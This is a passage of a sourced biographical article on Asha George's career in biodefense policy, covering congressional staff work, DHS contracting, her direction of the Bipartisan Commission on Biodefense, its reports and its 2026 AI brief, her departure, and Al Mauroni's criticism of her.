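That hearing shows the kind of work she inherited. Harman thought the intelligence office had gotten better at sharing information with state and local police but doubted that it shared enough with other parts of DHS headquarters. Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican, had heard that some DHS offices were giving states threat information without going through the fusion centers. Harman planned to send written questions to the other offices, including the Office of Health Affairs, which George already knew well.

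Republicans took control of the House in January 2011. King became chair of the full committee, which had 19 Republicans and 14 Democrats when it organized on January 26, according to the committee's *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security* (2011). Oversight of the DHS intelligence office and the Secret Service moved to a new Subcommittee on Counterterrorism and Intelligence under Patrick Meehan, a Pennsylvania Republican.

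George most likely left because the House majority changed. Her job depended on a Democratic chair, and The Org's profile lists her as serving on the committee in the 110th and 111th Congresses, the second of which ended in January 2011. But no source gives her reason, and she may already have been planning to leave.

### Contracting for DHS, 2011 to 2016

George then worked for DHS, the department she had been overseeing, through a contractor. From 2011 to 2015 she was analytic director at CENTRA Technology in Arlington, Virginia, where she advised DHS on WMD and helped fusion centers around the country. By her own account, she was also lead writer of the department's National Risk Profile for 2011 and 2012.

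A risk profile describes the main dangers to a country, city or industry and how they compare. At the September 2010 hearing, Caryn Wagner, who ran the DHS intelligence office, said the department treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequences. For a port, for example, analysts would estimate how likely an attack or a hurricane was, how well the port would withstand it, and how much harm would follow if it did not. This lets officials compare very different dangers when deciding where to spend money. The estimates are least certain for rare events such as biological attacks, because analysts have few past cases to study.

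George lists the profile as a 2013 publication of DHS's Homeland Infrastructure Threat and Risk Analysis Center. She had written a similar study of Houston for the center in 2012. DHS's Office of Infrastructure Protection sent her a letter of appreciation in 2013, which suggests the department valued her infrastructure work, though the letter, too, appears only in her CV.

At CENTRA, she also wrote about drug smugglers who flew ultralight aircraft over the Tohono O'odham Nation, and produced a strategic plan for a federal group that coordinated intelligence on air threats. She continued to work on biodefense, writing a paper on biological weapons in 2013 and serving on two DHS groups, one on biodefense and one on anthrax, from 2012 to 2014.

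In 2015 she moved to Strategic Operational Solutions in Vienna, Virginia, where she was a principal and fellow until 2016. She says she gave senior-level advice to DHS and other departments on running more efficiently and preventing waste and fraud. Healthcare Ready's *Asha George, DrPH* also mentions her consulting for DHS at the firm.

Both contracting jobs overlapped with George's first years at the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, as the Commission was then called. She dates her work there from 2014. Healthcare Ready describes her as co-directing the panel and "additionally" consulting. For about two years, she was helping to run an outside review of the country's biodefense while working for companies that advised DHS, one of the departments responsible for it. Her CV lists only years for these jobs, so it is not clear how she divided her time.

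## Directing the biodefense commission, 2014 to 2026

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense began in 2014 as an outside review of how well the United States could handle biological threats. It had no government authority, so it could not demand documents or direct agencies. Its influence came from its members, most of whom had held high office. Its co-chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator from Connecticut, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of DHS. Lieberman had chaired the Senate committee that handled S. 1649, the counterpart of the House bill George worked on.

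The Panel was privately funded from the start, according to the Atlantic Council's *About the commission*. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, received and managed its donations in the early years as its fiscal sponsor. In a later press release, the Atlantic Council (2025) listed Open Philanthropy and "other donors" as funders. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The press release does not identify who paid for the Panel's first year.

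The available sources do not explain how George got the job, and they differ on when she became executive director. George writes in her 2025 CV that she has held the title since 2014. HSToday, the website of Homeland Security Today, lists her as co-director in 2015 and executive director from January 2018, but does not name the other co-director. Marquis Who's Who lists her as executive director from 2016.

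HSToday is probably right that George co-directed the Panel. Healthcare Ready also describes her that way, and a CV can easily show someone's latest title for the whole period. Her last contracting job ended in 2016, so Marquis may be counting from the year the Panel became her main work.

George used the Panel's old name when she testified to Congress on June 26, 2019, and its new name, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, when she testified on October 17, so the name changed between those hearings.

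### From public meetings to policy

The Commission gathers much of its evidence at public meetings, where its members hear from officials and experts. On April 10, 2026, for example, it spent a day at the University of Michigan. The subjects included pandemic readiness, public health communication, and vaccine supply chains, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). The commissioners then publish reports and try to persuade the government to adopt their recommendations.

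The Panel released preliminary findings in 2015, soon after the Defense Department admitted that it had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to laboratories in 13 states and three countries. The timing probably helped the findings get attention, but some of the coverage was inaccurate. The Washington Examiner's *America not ready for a bioterror attack* warned of a "large-scale chemical attack", although anthrax is a bacterium and Jim Greenwood, the Panel member quoted in the article, was talking about pathogens.

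The full report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, came out in October 2015 with 33 recommendations, broken down into 87 action items. One was for a single national biodefense strategy to cover all the departments involved. Congress required such a strategy in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, which became law in December 2016. The first Trump administration issued it in 2018 and the Biden administration updated it in 2022, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*.

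This recommendation became law and then policy, but it is unclear how much credit the Panel deserves. Earlier administrations had already written strategies for parts of the problem, and the Atlantic Council article does not credit the Panel with this strategy, even though the article was meant to promote the Commission's advice.

The September 2026 article also shows that a strategy does little without people to carry it out. As many as thirty White House staff worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. After the second Trump administration's cuts, at times no official worked only on biosecurity, according to a *Washington Post* report that the article cites. The article calls for more staff, an updated strategy, and the national security advisor to take charge of biodefense.

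*Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), a follow-up by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, found that the government had completed only 3 of the Commission's 87 action items, according to HSToday. That was a poor result after more than five years, but the Commission was grading the government against its own list, and the count leaves out partial progress.

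*The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the fourteenth report of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, has 36 recommendations and 185 action items, more than twice as many as the first Blueprint. The Commission also proposed congressional hearings on all 36 recommendations. In the acknowledgments, the Commission thanks staff of the National Security Council and two other White House offices, so it evidently had access to the people it wanted to persuade.

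The Commission also addresses the general public. It worked with the novelist Max Brooks on a graphic novel about the history of germ warfare, and it has a podcast about biological threats in popular culture.

### What George did and what the commissioners decided

The Commission's reports list the commissioners separately from the staff. The 2021 report lists six commissioners, seven ex officio members and a staff of four led by George. By 2024 the staff had grown to five, including a deputy executive director, Ambika Bumb.

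The findings and recommendations are therefore the commissioners' own, even where George did much of the work behind them. She writes that she "develops and assesses recommendations" and conducts research. With so few colleagues, she must have had a large part in the reports, but they do not show who drafted which passages. HSToday credits "George's team" with finding that the government had completed only three items, which fairly describes staff work on a report issued in the commissioners' names.

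George was also the Commission's regular witness in Congress. On February 1, 2023, she gave the Commission's perspective at a House hearing on how to investigate the origins of pandemics and other biological events (George, 2023). Such investigations include attribution, which means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate and, if someone caused it, who. The subject was close to the joint investigations she had argued for in 2000.

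She similarly told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that "the nation remains at catastrophic biological risk", according to HSToday.

On September 16, 2025, she testified as an expert witness on agroterrorism (deliberate attacks on crops, livestock and food) before a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025). She had worked for the full committee until about 2011 and had been speaking and writing about threats to food since at least 2006. The invitations are good evidence that members of committees led by both parties found her useful, since Republicans ran the House in 2023 and 2025, but they do not show that Congress took her advice.

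### The Doomsday Clock and the Biden transition

In 2019 George joined the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The board sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The clock began as a warning about nuclear war, but the board now also considers biological threats. George, Suzet McKinney and David Relman wrote an article for Defense One, "The Doomsday Clock is Ticking on Biosecurity", urging countries to cooperate and invest more in global health.

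During the transition from the first Trump administration to Biden's, George worked on biodefense as part of the incoming administration's DHS review team, according to a National Academies biography. Her congressional jobs had also been with Democrats. The Commission calls itself bipartisan because its commissioners come from both parties.

### The move to the Atlantic Council

Lieberman died in March 2024. Donna Shalala, a health secretary under President Clinton and later a Democratic congresswoman, succeeded him as co-chair. Margaret Hamburg, who had run NTI's biological program when George worked there, was a commissioner by then. Anna Eshoo, a former Democratic congresswoman from California, joined in September 2025.

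On September 25, 2025, the Atlantic Council announced that the Commission would become part of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. Shalala and Ridge remained co-chairs, and George was to keep running the Commission, now with the title of director. Shalala said the move would help the Commission expand its work abroad. The Commission planned to hold its first public forum at the Council's headquarters on December 9.

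The Commission continued to publish after the move, releasing *Promote the Antidote*, a plan for reducing the risk from toxins, in May 2026. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so they fall between biological and chemical weapons. The plan lists George as director.

The Commission turned next to artificial intelligence. It held a public meeting on June 4, 2026, which the Atlantic Council's *Pandora’s prompt* (2026) advertised as a look at the biological threat "through the lens of artificial intelligence capabilities". In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI the sixteenth priority in its 2021 technology plan. The commissioners warned that AI can help people with modest scientific training plan how to obtain a biological weapon, and that AI tools can redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial DNA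 screening misses them. They cite a 2025 paper in *Science* for the second warning but give no source for the trials behind the first. They also expected AI to help spot outbreaks and design medicines, and wanted the government to pay for secure testing of AI models before release. The brief names no staff, and the web page introducing it, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), credits only the Commission. George was director at the time, but there is better evidence of relevant expertise for her colleague John T. O'Brien. He had studied AI and biosecurity at Oxford, according to the Atlantic Council's *John T. O’Brien*, and the brief cites a 2020 paper he co-wrote.

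### Departure

George had apparently left the Commission by November 23, 2026, when *The Continued Death of Bioexpertise* (Mauroni, 2026) called her its "former executive director". The Atlantic Council still listed her as director in August, and the Commission itself did in September. If those listings were up to date, she left in the fall, but organizations often leave old biographies online. The available sources do not give the date of her departure, the reason for it or her successor.

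Mauroni's remark is the only evidence that she left. His argument does not depend on it, so he had little reason to invent it. He describes her seat on the Bulletin's board as current.

### Mauroni's criticism

Al Mauroni, a policy analyst, responded to a short video in which George answered questions for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about public health, biological weapons and the Doomsday Clock. Mauroni has 40 years of experience in US military chemical and biological defense, according to the Bulletin's *Al Mauroni*. He argued that people might trust George on biological weapons because of her professional positions, but that she should not be treated as an authority on the subject. He called some of her statements "bizarre", including several about public health.

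George said that if a pandemic like COVID-19 happened now, "we wouldn't be tracking it" and the country would not know whether it was in danger "until it got here". She blamed cuts to federal public health work and said the government was pushing states to prepare on their own. Mauroni thought she was confusing the health cuts with a separate plan to make states more responsible for disasters. He also doubted that state epidemiologists would miss a major outbreak or that any president would ignore one.

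Mauroni's answer only partly addresses George's point. She was talking about detecting a disease before it arrives from abroad, and state epidemiologists mostly detect one after people in their state are ill. Mauroni also accepts that the health cuts were significant and criticizes the government for not supporting the World Health Organization. But George overstated her case, because having fewer federal staff would make warnings slower and less reliable rather than eliminate them.

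On vaccines, Mauroni is more convincing. George was unsure whether Mexico had ever been officially free of measles, and Mauroni points out that it had been for decades. She also said that a population weakened by disease would let a stronger country "push us around and take over". Mauroni mocked the idea that lower vaccination rates could lead to an invasion, and George did not explain how they would. A more modest version of her argument is that disease can keep soldiers from deploying. She knew that problem from the Army, but she did not make that argument in the video.

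The third dispute is mostly about style. George said that poor public health in one country affects others, citing COVID-19. Mauroni called her answer "word salad" but agreed with the point.

Much of George's record counts against Mauroni's conclusion. She had worked on biodefense for years, from the Laboratory Response Network to H.R. 5498, before her roughly twelve years at the Commission. Most of this work, though, was about whether laboratories, agencies and health departments were ready for an attack, and neither her degrees nor her Army jobs centered on biological weapons. She is therefore a stronger authority on preparedness than on how a weapon works or what an enemy would do with one. Mauroni has the opposite background and acknowledges that he has no graduate degree in public health.

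His complaint is part of a wider argument about the field. A week earlier, in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) objected to the word "biodefense" because people often use it to mean only the response to an attack, though the Commission uses it much more broadly. He also wrote that the government's program against biological attacks is "not particularly deep or sophisticated". George had been telling Congress something similar for years. The available sources include no reply from her.
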